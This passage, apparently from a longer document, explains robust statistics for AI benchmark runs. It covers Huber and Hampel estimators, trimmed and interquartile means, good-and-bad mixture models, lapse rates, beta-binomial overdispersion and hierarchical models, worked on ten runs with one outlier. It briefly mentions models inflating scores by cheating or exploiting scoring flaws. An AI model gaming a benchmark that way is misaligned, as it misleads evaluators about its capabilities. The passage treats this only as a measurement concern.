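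The mean minimises the sum of squared distances from the scores, and the median minimises the sum of plain distances. Huber's estimator combines the two by squaring small distances but letting the penalty for larger ones grow only linearly. The penalty changes at a distance of c times a robust estimate of the standard deviation, and many analysts set c to 1.5. Estimators that minimise a sum of penalties are called M-estimators.

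One way to find the minimum is to winsorise repeatedly. With the 35 in the data, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start from the median, 62.5. The median absolute deviation is 1.5. Dividing it by 0.6745, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normal data, gives 2.22.
2. Multiply 2.22 by 1.5 to get 3.34. The limits are 3.34 points on either side of 62.5, or 59.16 and 65.84.
3. Only the 35 lies outside the limits. Change it to 59.16 and average the ten scores, which gives 62.42.
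4. Centre the limits on 62.42. The lower limit is now 59.08, and the new average is 62.41. Further steps hardly change it.

Starting from the mean instead of the median gives successive estimates of 60.0, 61.87, 62.35, 62.40 and 62.41. A weighted average also gives 62.41 if each of the nine ordinary runs has a weight of 1 and the 35 has a weight of 0.12. With the 90 in place of the 35, the estimate is 63.02.

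The choice of c depends on how much contamination the evaluator expects. The Committee suggested 2.0 if about 1% of the data are outliers, 1.4 if about 5% are, and a smaller value when in doubt. With c at 1.5, the efficiency is about 96% in large samples. Anscombe and Guttman's insurance "premium" is then a variance about 4% higher than the mean's when all the data are good, compared with about 57% higher for the median.

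The table adds the case that defeated Grubbs's test, in which two of the ten runs score 35.

| Estimator | With the 35 | With the 90 | With two 35s | Bad runs that break it, out of ten | Efficiency in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60.0 | 65.5 | 57.4 | 1 | 100% |
| Median | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 5 | 64% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 62.5 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 2 | 94% |
| 20% trimmed mean | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 3 | 87% |
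| 20% winsorised mean | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 3 | 91% |
| Huber's estimator, c = 1.5 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 5 | 96% |

Huber's estimator always leaves a distant run some influence, but Hampel proposed a version that gradually reduces it to zero. A score's influence grows with its distance from the centre up to 2.5 median absolute deviations, stays constant up to 4.5, and then declines to zero at 9.5. The run that scored 35 is about 18 median absolute deviations from the centre, so it has no influence, and the estimate is 62.8, the same as after rejecting it. A run at the edge of the ordinary range would lose its influence gradually.

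These methods need more than a few runs. With two values, Huber's estimator always equals the mean. With three, the result can depend on how the analyst estimates the scale, as the Committee showed with the values 2.9, 3.1 and 28.95. The estimator gives 3.2 if the analyst fixes the scale from the median absolute deviation, but 11.65, the plain mean, if the analyst estimates the scale and the centre together. The first calculation treats the data as two good values and an outlier, and the second treats them as three values that vary widely. Deciding which is right requires other data.

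### An honest interval after trimming

An evaluator who trims still needs a standard error. Calculating it from the six scores that remain, as though there had never been any others, gives 0.43, which is too small because trimming has removed the extremes. The usual correction uses the winsorised scores:

standard error = s / ((1 − 2a)√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the ten scores after winsorising, a is the share trimmed from each end, and n is the number of runs. With the score of 35 included, s is 1.27, so the standard error is 1.27 / (0.6 × 3.16), or 0.67. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, one less than the six scores left after trimming. The interval runs from 60.8 to 64.2.

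That interval is wider than the 61.7 to 63.9 from rejecting the 35, and much narrower than the 53.6 to 66.4 from keeping it at full weight. The Committee's 2001 brief on robust statistics advises readers to treat confidence limits from robust methods as suggestive, not exact. This advice is sensible with ten runs, because the formula relies on a large-sample approximation and on the ordinary scores being roughly symmetrical.

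### Robust estimators on real measurements

Much of the theoretical case rests on invented distributions. John Tukey, for example, studied mixtures of a standard normal distribution and a second distribution with the same centre but three times the standard deviation, so many values from the wider one look ordinary. According to Hampel, when the wider one supplies 10% of the data, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, below the median's, while a trimmed mean that removes 6% from each end stays above about 95%. Even careful measurements without clear outliers tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution. Hampel calculated that the mean's efficiency for such data would typically be between 80 and 93%.

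Real measurements can show whether these gains matter if someone later learns the true value. In *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, Stigler (1977) applied eleven estimators to each of 20 historical data sets and compared the results with modern values. The data came from measurements of the sun's parallax in 1761, the density of the earth in 1798 and the speed of light around 1880. Light trimming improved somewhat on the mean, but the mean did as well as or better than many of the newer estimators.

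Stigler's result weakens the case for elaborate estimators more than the case for trimming. His test also includes errors that no estimator could remove. If an instrument reads 1% too low every time, the mean and the median are both 1% too low. Similarly, if a benchmark's faulty grader marks some correct answers wrong in all ten runs, the mean and median scores are both too low. A robust estimator protects only against faults that affect a minority of runs.

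An experienced evaluator could instead look at the scores and leave out any that seem wrong. *Statisticians Are Fairly Robust Estimators of Location* (Relles and Rogers, 1977) tested this kind of judgement by giving statisticians simulated samples and comparing their estimates with those of robust formulas. The statisticians avoided the very large errors that can affect the ordinary mean, but the best formulas did better. Using simulated data meant that the right answer was known, but it also meant that the statisticians had none of the background knowledge they would have in practice, such as what an evaluator can learn from reading the logs. However, formulas cannot favour one model over another because someone hopes it will win.

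### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

Trimmed means became popular in AI research through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers usually train a new agent from scratch for each run, so results vary much more than when an evaluator retests a finished model. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that researchers typically compared algorithms on only three to ten runs and often reported a single number without a measure of uncertainty.

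"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested how reliable comparisons based on a few runs are. It used 100 training runs of each of five algorithms on each of 26 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 0 was random play and 1 was an average human player. It then recalculated the results from smaller sets of runs drawn at random from the 100, to simulate a researcher who had done only a few. The usual summary, the median of the 26 average game scores, was still substantially uncertain with 50 runs. With that summary, a researcher needed about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% improvement.

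Agarwal and colleagues instead recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It gave much narrower intervals and detected the same improvements with far fewer runs. It also uses more of the data than the median across games, which would not change if the score on nearly half the games fell to zero.

One way to limit an anomalous run's influence is to pool the scores from all runs and tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. With ten runs on 26 games, this drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65 of 260 scores. If games differ in difficulty more than runs differ from one another, most of the dropped scores come from the hardest and easiest games, and scores from an anomalous run can remain in the average.

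Suppose a model always scores 10, 40, 60 and 95 on a benchmark's four tasks, and the evaluator runs the benchmark ten times. The pooled interquartile mean, taken over all 40 scores, is 50. If a fault halves all four scores in one run, the pooled method removes the 5 but keeps the 20, 30 and 47.5, and the result falls by 3.1 points to 46.9. The plain mean falls by only 2.6 points, from 51.3 to 48.7. If the evaluator instead averages the scores within each run and then takes the interquartile mean of the ten averages, the result stays at 51.3, so the order of averaging and trimming matters more here than the choice of estimator.

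The pooled method addresses the problem Agarwal and colleagues raised of how to compare algorithms when a few games with enormous scores dominate the mean. It was not meant to detect a crashed server. An evaluator who reports an interquartile mean should say which scores went into it.

### Trimming in current benchmarks

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the interquartile mean. In *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), models write kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on AI chips. The paper reports the geometric mean speedup across tasks in all its main tables and uses the interquartile mean and the median as secondary summaries. It also repeats one configuration five times on all 210 tasks. That configuration solved between 20 and 26 tasks per run, and the paper summarizes the five runs with an ordinary mean and standard deviation.

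Heidrich, Heidemann and colleagues (2026) trimmed across runs in *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning*. They trained each fraud-detection model with ten random seeds, dropped the lowest and highest scores, and averaged the other eight. This 10% trimmed mean would give 62.5 or 63.0 in the running example.

MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, follows a similar rule. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, submitters run each benchmark a fixed number of times, which varies by benchmark, then discard the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. AMD's instructions for reproducing its 2026 submission to version 6.0 use ten runs for fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 70B.

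Averaging ten runs after discarding the fastest and slowest is again a 10% trimmed mean, so it protects against one bad run at each end but not against two slow ones. The rule suits a competition because submitters cannot choose which results to drop. Some variation remains, which MLCommons puts at very roughly ±2.5% for image benchmarks and ±5% for others.

Benchmarks that time AI-written programs use several robust summaries. *Xe-Forge* (2026) removes the shortest and longest times before averaging. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) reports the median speedup over paired timings of the old and new programs, and checks their stability with the median absolute deviation. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of GPU programs, takes the median of 50 timings in each of five trials and then the smallest of the five medians. *KernelShift* (2026) uses the shortest of 50 timings.

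Taking the minimum makes sense for timings because interference from other software almost always slows a program down, so the fastest run is usually the least disturbed. Capability scores can be distorted in either direction, since a crash lowers a score and an exploited scoring flaw raises it. Reporting the best of ten runs would remove the effect of crashes but still include scores inflated by cheating.

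### Faults that trimming can hide

A routine that always outputs 62.5 may give nobody a reason to look at the run that scored 35. If a broken server caused that score, it could spoil the next batch too, and if the model's own behaviour caused it, the evaluator has missed a finding. Rejection at least draws attention to the run, because someone has to remove it.

But robust estimates can also make anomalous runs easier to find. The Committee's 2001 brief recommends subtracting the robust centre from each value and dividing by the robust standard deviation. Any result beyond about 2.5 in either direction deserves investigation. For the ten runs with the 35, the more elaborate version of Huber's method gives a centre of 62.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8. The 35 is then about 15 standard deviations from the centre, and no other run is more than 1.4 away. In Grubbs's test, which uses the ordinary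 mean and standard deviation, the 35 is only 2.8 standard deviations away. The Committee also advised analysts who process data automatically to compare the robust and ordinary estimates and examine the data when they differ markedly. In the example, the difference between the median of 62.5 and the mean of 60.0 would prompt that examination.

This reply works only if the evaluator publishes all the scores, or at least both summaries. Readers can't see the gap if a leaderboard shows only a trimmed mean.

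### When the average is the target

If the model itself collapses in one run out of ten, its long-run average is 60.0, but the median and the 20% trimmed mean would settle near 62.6 no matter how many runs the evaluator added. A second model that scored 62 in every run would rank lower on both robust measures, even though it would solve more tasks in the long run.

Hampel wrote that robust methods do not apply when the things being measured really do vary widely and the analyst wants their expected value, as with the average of a set of incomes. He thought such cases were much rarer than people suppose, because analysts more often want a value that represents the bulk of the data. The 2001 brief adds that robust estimates can mislead anyone who uses them to predict future values, because they do not account for how often outliers will occur.

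The choice of estimate therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A company that plans to run an agent thousands of times needs the average, including the collapses. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model performs when the test works properly can use a robust estimate, but only if faults in the test caused the collapses. Reporting a trimmed mean as "average performance" confuses these two quantities.

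### Scores that fall into clusters

The median can be less stable than the mean when scores fall into separate groups. *Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings* (Bernstein, 2025) gives the example of counting the flips of a fair coin needed to get heads. Half of all counts are 1, and half are 2 or more. The median of a large sample is therefore usually 1 or 2, depending on whether slightly more or fewer than half of the first flips came up heads.

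Bernstein met the same problem when timing cryptographic software that repeats a step until it succeeds. For one program, one or two attempts were enough in 49.4% of cases, so the median lay next to a large jump in the timings. One sample of 93 timings had a median of about 270 million processor cycles, although the true median was about 320 million. Even a sample of 10,000 timings could have either median.

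An AI agent could produce similar clusters if it settles early on one of two strategies. Suppose it scores 50 with one and 63 with the other, and chooses each half the time. The median of ten runs is 56.5 if the runs split evenly, which happens about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the median is 50 or 63, so two evaluators testing the same agent could easily report results 13 points apart.

Bernstein recommends averaging over a range in the middle of the data, as the interquartile mean does, or taking separate averages over three ranges to show the spread as well. Each of the three ranges covers a quarter of the sorted data, and they are centred on the first quartile, the median and the third quartile. He compared the middle average with the ordinary median on about 2.5 million sets of timings from one computer. The two results differed by more than 1% in about 5,900 sets, or 0.2%, but the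 largest differences were 21% in one direction and 40% in the other.

Trimmed means have a related weakness when the trimming point falls in a gap between groups of values. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean* (Stigler, 1973) proves that the trimmed mean then does not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples, and inferences from it can be severely biased. One remedy is to give extreme values gradually less weight instead of dropping them. Bernstein prefers the simpler interquartile mean and sees no need for normality if the data themselves have jumps.

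For the agent with two strategies, the interquartile mean is 53.9 if six of the ten runs score 50, and 59.1 if only four do. The median rises from 50 to 63, while the plain mean changes least, from 55.2 to 57.8. Both strategies are part of the model's behaviour, so there is no bad run to guard against.

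## The case for modelling some runs as contaminated

A trimmed mean or Huber's estimator limits the influence of an outlying score without explaining what produced it. The statistician George Box, in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), called the emphasis on ad hoc robust estimation mistaken. He wanted to keep classical estimation but use models closer to reality. On this view, an evaluator who believes that servers sometimes crash should include crashes in the model.

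A two-component mixture model, like Huber's contamination model, assumes that each run comes from a faulty process with probability ε, but it also specifies which scores the faulty process tends to produce. This extra assumption lets the evaluator calculate the probability that a particular run is contaminated. Writers on these models usually call contaminated data "bad" and the rest "good".

### The probability that a run is bad

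Suppose that scores from good runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a bad run is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. The probability density of a score x, meaning its probability per percentage point, is then

p(x) = (1 − ε) × N(x) + ε/100

where N(x) = exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) is the normal density. The likelihood of all ten scores is the product of ten such terms. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a run with score x is bad is the second term's share of the total:

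P(bad) = (ε/100) / p(x)

With μ = 63, σ = 1.5 and ε = 0.05, a score of 57 lies four standard deviations below the mean, where the normal density is 0.000089. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.000085 for a good run, compared with 0.05/100, or 0.0005, for a bad one. The probability that the run is bad is therefore 0.0005/0.000585, or 86%. The table gives this probability for other scores and values of ε.

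| Score | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3% | 1% | 6% |
| 58 | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 57 | 53% | 86% | 97% |
| 35 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of ε matters a great deal for the scores of 57 and 58, but not for the 35. Even if the evaluator had set the chance of a fault at one in a billion, the run that scored 35 would still almost certainly be bad, because under a normal distribution a good run is so much less likely than a bad one to score that low. In his chapter on outliers in *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) connects the problem to this effect, in which astonishing data revive a "dead" hypothesis.

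The evaluator can now estimate μ as a weighted average of the scores, weighting each run by its probability of being good. In the table below, the mixture keeps σ at 1.5 and ε at 5%, and estimates μ from the ten scores.

| Method | Tenth run 58 | Tenth run 57 | Tenth run 35 | Two runs of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grubbs's test, then the mean | 62.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 | 57.4 |
| Huber's estimator, c = 1.5 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
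| Mixture model | 62.3 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

As one run's score falls from 58 to 57, the mixture estimate rises gradually, without the jump that Grubbs's test produces. The mixture estimate also avoids masking when two runs score 35, partly because the evaluator has supplied σ instead of estimating it from scores that include the bad ones.

These probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that good runs follow a normal distribution. A t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but produces many more extreme values. If good runs follow that distribution instead, with the same centre and scale, the probability that the 57 is bad falls from 86% to 8%, while the probability for the 35 is still 97%. The results are just as sensitive to σ. Halving it to 0.75 raises the probability that an ordinary-looking 60 is bad from 1% to 75%.

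### Averaging over the possible labels

George Box and George Tiao introduced this approach in 1968. Guttman and Peña (1992), in *A Bayesian Look at Diagnostics in the Univariate Linear Model*, describe their estimate as a weighted average over all possible labellings of the observations as good or bad. Ten runs have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible labellings. The analyst computes an estimate for each labelling as if it were correct, then weights that estimate by the labelling's probability given the data, so no run is discarded outright.

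Box and Tiao assumed that bad observations have the same mean as good ones but a larger variance. Later models shifted the mean instead, which describes a crash better because a crash can only lower a score. Under Box and Tiao's assumption, we would still learn a little about μ from a run that scored 35, whereas we learn nothing from it if bad scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

These models were difficult to compute for a long time. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) quote a 1980 complaint that three of them were usable only with small samples, unless the analyst considered at most two outliers. They showed that Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown quantity at random in turn, made the calculation simple. The calculation is also short if each run is independently bad with probability ε, because the sum over all 1,024 labellings then equals the product of ten terms given above. Press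 (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, reports running the long calculation on 15 measurements before a colleague pointed this out.

Press applied the method to 13 published measurements of the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Astronomers had used a variety of techniques and reached incompatible values. He assumed that the error of a good measurement followed a normal distribution with the published uncertainty, and that the error of a bad one had a standard deviation of 30 km/s/Mpc. From the combined measurements, he found a 95% probability that the constant was between 66 and 82 km/s/Mpc. Most of the measurements had about a 75% chance of being good, and the probability that all 13 were bad was 0.3%.

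In an ordinary weighted average, a researcher with an eccentric value can pull the result towards it by claiming a very small uncertainty. In Press's method, claiming a smaller uncertainty eventually reduces the measurement's weight, because the measurement becomes more likely to be bad. However, the method assumes that errors are independent, and Press warned that someone could "stuff the ballot box" with repeated measurements that share the same error. The same problem arises in an evaluation if one broken server produces several similar low scores.

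In *Dealing with Duff Data*, Sivia simulated data from a straight line with a slope of 10, with noise and some corrupted points. Ordinary least squares gave a slope of −1.5 ± 0.8, while the good-and-bad mixture gave 9.7 ± 0.9. A more cautious model, in which every stated uncertainty might be too small by any factor, gave 10.0 ± 1.7. The cautious model generally makes the final uncertainty about twice as large as necessary, even when the data are sound. The mixture avoids this, but it was harder to fit because its likelihood can have several peaks, and a search that started from the least-squares answer often failed to find the right one.

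Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010), in *Data analysis recipes*, recommend such a mixture over sigma clipping, in which astronomers remove points beyond a set limit, refit, and repeat until no points exceed it. Clipping can give different answers from different starting points, with no principled way to choose between them. It also has no penalty for removing data, so a tight enough limit can leave only two points. In the mixture, each bad label multiplies the probability by ε, so the model attributes a score to a fault only when the score would be improbable enough in a sound run to outweigh that factor.

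Hogg and colleagues concede that their model of the bad points must be wrong in detail, but they argue that the benefit comes from modelling those points at all. They also argue that the priors hardly matter when there are many data points and most are good. Ten runs are too few to meet that condition, so the priors may affect the result.

### Estimating μ, σ and ε from ten runs

The probabilities in the first table took all three parameters as known. An evaluator who doesn't know them can estimate them together by alternating between two steps:

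1. Using provisional values of μ, σ and ε, calculate the probability that each run is bad.
2. Set μ and σ to the weighted mean and standard deviation of the scores, using each run's probability of being good as its weight. Set ε to the average probability of being bad. Return to step 1 until the values settle.

For the ten runs including the 35, this gives a μ of 62.8, a σ of 1.3 and an ε of about 11%. The procedure needs a lower limit on σ. Otherwise the likelihood can grow without bound when μ equals one score, σ shrinks towards zero and every other run is labelled bad.

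In a full Bayesian analysis, the evaluator states a prior distribution for each parameter and averages over all the possible values, giving more weight to those that explain the data better. For μ this changes little in the example, because nine scores lie close together. The nine runs also give a rough idea of σ. But the only evidence about ε is one bad run in ten, so the estimate of ε depends heavily on the prior. If the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the estimate is 17%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 41%. If the prior is instead centred on 5% and as informative as 20 earlier runs, the same ten scores give an estimate of 7%, with an interval from 1% to 18%.

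The ten runs contain even less information about the distribution of bad scores, since only one bad score is available. The evaluator chose to assume an even spread from 0 to 100. If the evaluator had instead assumed that bad runs scatter around 35 with a standard deviation of 10, the probability that a run scoring 57 is bad would be 68% instead of 86%. If the only fault considered were cheating that produced scores around 90, give or take 5, the probability would be practically zero.

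With fewer runs, even μ can be in doubt. In Sivia's simulation, two strongly conflicting measurements produce two separate peaks in the posterior for μ, because one measurement is probably bad but nothing indicates which. Suppose two runs score 63 and 35, with σ known to be 1.5 from earlier work, ε at 5%, and any μ from 0 to 100 equally plausible at first. Each run then has a 49% chance of being the only good one. If a third run scores 62, the probability that the 35 is the only bad run rises to 99%. The mixture succeeds with three runs, where a rule that estimates σ from the same scores would fail, mostly because the mixture starts with more information.

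Earlier runs are therefore the best source for the priors. An evaluator who has found six server faults in 200 past runs can start with ε near 3% and use those six runs' scores to describe how a fault affects results. *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas* (2026) describes a system for analysing fusion experiments that uses a version of Box and Tiao's mixture and fixes these parameters in advance to keep unattended analyses stable. The system also calculates an outlier probability for each measuring channel, and a channel with high probabilities over many time slices may have a systematic fault. An AI evaluator could compare machines or graders in the same way.

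### Lapses in pass-or-fail results

Even when attempts can only pass or fail, a failure on a very easy task can be surprising. Psychologists who test perception call such failures lapses, as when a subject blinks and misses an obvious signal. Wichmann and Hill wrote about lapse rates in 2001, and Copas wrote about the wider problem of contaminated binary regression in 1988.

Evaluators often fit a curve F that gives the probability of success at each level of difficulty. A common choice is the logistic curve, which runs smoothly from near 1 for easy tasks to near 0 for hard ones. A model with lapses adds a floor and a ceiling:

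P(success) = g + (1 − g − λ) × F

Here λ is the probability of failing no matter how easy the task is, so the curve levels off at 1 − λ. The floor g is the probability of succeeding no matter how hard the task is, for instance by guessing or through a grading flaw. Psychometricians have used a ceiling below 100% for decades. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites a version that Barton and Lord published in 1981.

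To see what happens without a ceiling, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

| Task length | Successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 18 |
| 1 hour | 10 |
| 4 hours | 2 |

An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length matches these results almost exactly. The model's success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 80% on tasks of about 25 minutes.

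If one of the 20 successes on the shortest tasks becomes a failure, perhaps because a tool timed out, the slope of the fitted curve falls by about a third, even though only one of the 80 attempts has changed. The original curve gave such a failure a probability of about 1 in 6,600, and the whole curve has to flatten to make it less improbable. The estimated task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time drops from 25 minutes to about 14, and the fitted success rate on 15-minute tasks is 79%, although the model solved 90% of them.

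With g at zero and λ fixed at 2%, the failure hardly affects the fit, and the 80% point stays at about 25 minutes. The calculation also gives the probability that each failure is a lapse, as it did for runs. This probability is over 99% for the failure on a 14-second task but 4% for a failure on a one-hour task, since the model often fails one-hour tasks anyway.

As with ε, the data may contain little information about λ. One failure in 20 very easy attempts is compatible with a lapse rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so the evaluator needs many easy tasks or a prior. The lapse term can also hide a real weakness, such as one kind of easy task that the model fails every time.

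Robust estimation can fit such curves without a lapse term. Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, show that in an ordinary probit fit, which uses a curve much like the logistic, a single response's influence has no upper limit as the response moves further from the curve. They study alternative fitting criteria that cap this influence. In simulations with 400 observations, they replaced some outcomes with ones generated by the reversed curve. Fits with capped influence classified new cases more accurately than the ordinary fit, and stronger caps worked better as the share of replaced outcomes grew.

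### Widening the spread instead

Another option is to assume that results vary more than the simplest model allows, without calling any run bad. The simplest model for repeated pass-or-fail attempts is the binomial, in which every attempt at a task has the same probability p of success and attempts are independent, like tosses of one biased coin. In the beta-binomial model, p itself varies between batches of attempts. It follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For m attempts the variance of the number of successes is

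m × p(1 − p) × (m + κ)/(1 + κ)

where p is now the average probability and κ describes how tightly the probabilities cluster around it. With ten attempts, a p of 0.5 and a κ of 4, the standard deviation is 2.6 successes instead of the binomial's 1.6. Statisticians call the excess overdispersion.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted such a model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Their model separates each agent's ability from each task's difficulty and uses a single parameter, κ, for the extra variation. It fitted both benchmarks markedly better than the binomial version. The ranking of agents hardly changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty, which affects comparisons between pairs of agents.

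A similar pattern appears in *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real security flaws. Repeated passes over the same flaw were more alike than independent attempts would be, and a beta-binomial statistical model predicted held-out results better than a binomial one, by 155 points with a standard error of 21.

Neither result shows why the extra variation occurs. It could come from servers that fail for a whole batch, or from an agent whose first decision affects everything that follows. A beta distribution for the overall success rate, fitted to the ten runs' mean of 60.0 and standard deviation of 8.9, predicts that about a third of future runs will score outside the range from 51 to 69, although nine of the ten scored between 61 and 65. The run that scored 35 makes the distribution too wide for the ordinary runs, yet 35 is still a rare score under it. A mixture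 seems to suit one extreme run among nine steady ones better, because the beta-binomial is suited to variation that affects many runs a little.

Some evaluators also use beta distributions to describe how success rates vary between tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each. The fitted distributions were concentrated near 0 and 1 because most problems were either almost always or almost never solved.

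*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits mixtures of up to four beta distributions to predict results over many attempts from a few. Each component describes a group of tasks with similar success rates, and none represents faulty runs. On a large set of graduate-level science questions, the method used five attempts per question to estimate measures that depend on 60 attempts, with an average error of 1.4 percentage points. Inserting the raw success rates into the formulas gave an error of 13.7 points. The model assumes that attempts at a task are independent once its success rate is fixed, so a crash that spoils many attempts at once would violate this assumption.

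Hierarchical models handle variation at several levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The framework groups results by task, tasks by subdomain (such as a particular coding benchmark), and subdomains by domain (such as coding or reasoning). It estimates all the levels together and pulls each group's estimate partly towards the others, most strongly for groups with little data. Luettgau and colleagues especially recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per group, where they consider conventional t-tests unreliable.

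In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The framework estimated its success rate at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average across all questions was close to the reasoning estimate because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the estimates for the two domains, with a much wider interval. *Beyond the Singular* proposes another hierarchical model, which includes both the characteristics of a benchmark and the randomness of a model's answers.

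HiBayES uses a binomial model for the results and normal distributions for the differences between groups, and it requires the analyst to state the priors. The published examples have no component for faulty runs, so failures caused by a server crash would count as genuine. Pulling the runs' estimates together does little to correct this error. If the ten example runs each had 500 tasks and the variation between runs was estimated from the scores, a simple hierarchical model would move the score of 35 only to about 36.5.

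These comparisons on AI data address a narrower question than how to treat the tenth run. Buran and Čadek and *HoF-Bench* compare the beta-binomial with the binomial, Tironi and colleagues compare their mixture with direct estimates, and Luettgau and colleagues compare HiBayES with t-tests. None of the four compares outlier rejection, a trimmed mean and a mixture with a bad component on repeated runs. The evidence that such a mixture recovers the right answer comes from simulations like Sivia's and from fields such as astronomy.

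### When the second component is real

The most serious objection to the mixture is that, like Grubbs's test, it can't distinguish a fault in the test from a genuine collapse by the AI model. Both can produce the same "bad" scores and therefore the same fitted μ, σ and ε. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, prove a related result about question phrasing, where scores alone may not separate a model's true accuracy from a constant bias.

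The mixture at least describes both groups of runs. An evaluator who fits it can report that about nine runs in ten average 62.8 and that the rest score far lower, without deciding what the second group is. An evaluator who reports only μ conceals the choice to treat the low runs separately, much as an unreported rejection would. Sivia saw a similar danger, that the method's convenience may tempt people not to think about what caused the unexpected data or how to fix it.

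Proponents can reply that the labels need not depend on scores alone. Suppose the evaluator assumes that 95% of runs are ordinary, 3% reflect faults in the test, and 2% are genuine collapses by the model. Faults and collapses are each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 100. A score of 35 rules out an ordinary run, but the odds of a fault versus a collapse remain 3 to 2, as the evaluator assumed.

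The evaluator then reads the transcript, the record of everything the model and its tools did during the run. Suppose a server error appears in 90% of runs with a fault and in 1% of genuine collapses. If the transcript contains a server error, the odds in favour of a fault rise from 3:2 to 135:1, a probability of over 99%. If it doesn't, the probability of a fault falls from 60% to 13%, and the score of 35 probably reflects the model's own performance. The evaluator has to estimate the 90% and 1% figures from earlier runs whose causes are known.

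## The case for full weight, and for treating the extreme run as the finding

If the transcript shows that the model itself produced the 35, the run is a valid observation. An evaluator estimating the model's average success rate then has no reason to give it less than full weight, and the mean is 60.0. A valid 90 gets full weight for the same reason, which makes the mean 65.5. Some evaluators would report the 90 as the main result because it shows what the model can achieve.

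### Which average?

AI 800-3, a February 2026 NIST report, distinguishes two averages that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would perform on the much larger population of similar questions.

Suppose the test in the example has 500 questions. The mean of the nine ordinary runs has a standard error of 0.5 as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the questions stay the same and only the model's answers vary. Its standard error as an estimate of generalized accuracy is about 1.7, because the choice of questions adds noise that more runs can't remove.

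According to NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, calculated from the spread across questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy.

Both averages include the model's random behaviour, so any collapses count towards both. Adding the 35 raises the two standard errors to 2.8 and about 3.3.

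### The bias from removing valid runs

Suppose the model collapses to 35 in one run in 20 and averages 62.8 otherwise, so its true average is 61.4. An evaluator who takes ten runs and reports the plain mean will usually miss this figure. About 60% of such batches contain no collapse and average 62.8, while 32% contain one and average 60.0. Over many batches, though, the reported means average 61.4.

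An evaluator who applies Grubbs's test to each batch removes every collapse that occurs alone. When a batch contains two or more, they inflate the standard deviation and the test misses them, an effect called masking. With this procedure, the reported means average about 62.3, which is 0.9 points too high, and running more batches does not reduce the bias.

For a single batch of ten, the two methods are about equally accurate, with a root-mean-square error of about 2 points. The plain mean is unbiased but varies more. Over ten batches, its error falls to 0.6 points, while the error after Grubbs's test falls only to 1.0. The argument for full weight is therefore stronger when evaluators will pool or repeat their results than when they test a model once.

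Removing rare successes causes the opposite bias, and on a hard task it can reduce the result to zero.

Even full weight may be too little for some failures. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that accuracy scores treat all failures alike, whether an agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a production database. It recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the range of severity alongside the average.

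### What it means for a model to have a capability

The argument for reporting the 90 starts from the idea that a capability is what a system can do. A high jumper who has cleared 2.20 metres once can jump 2.20 metres, whatever their average height. But a beginner who hits the bullseye with one dart in fifty can't hit the bullseye in the usual sense of "can". A single run of 90 might resemble either case.

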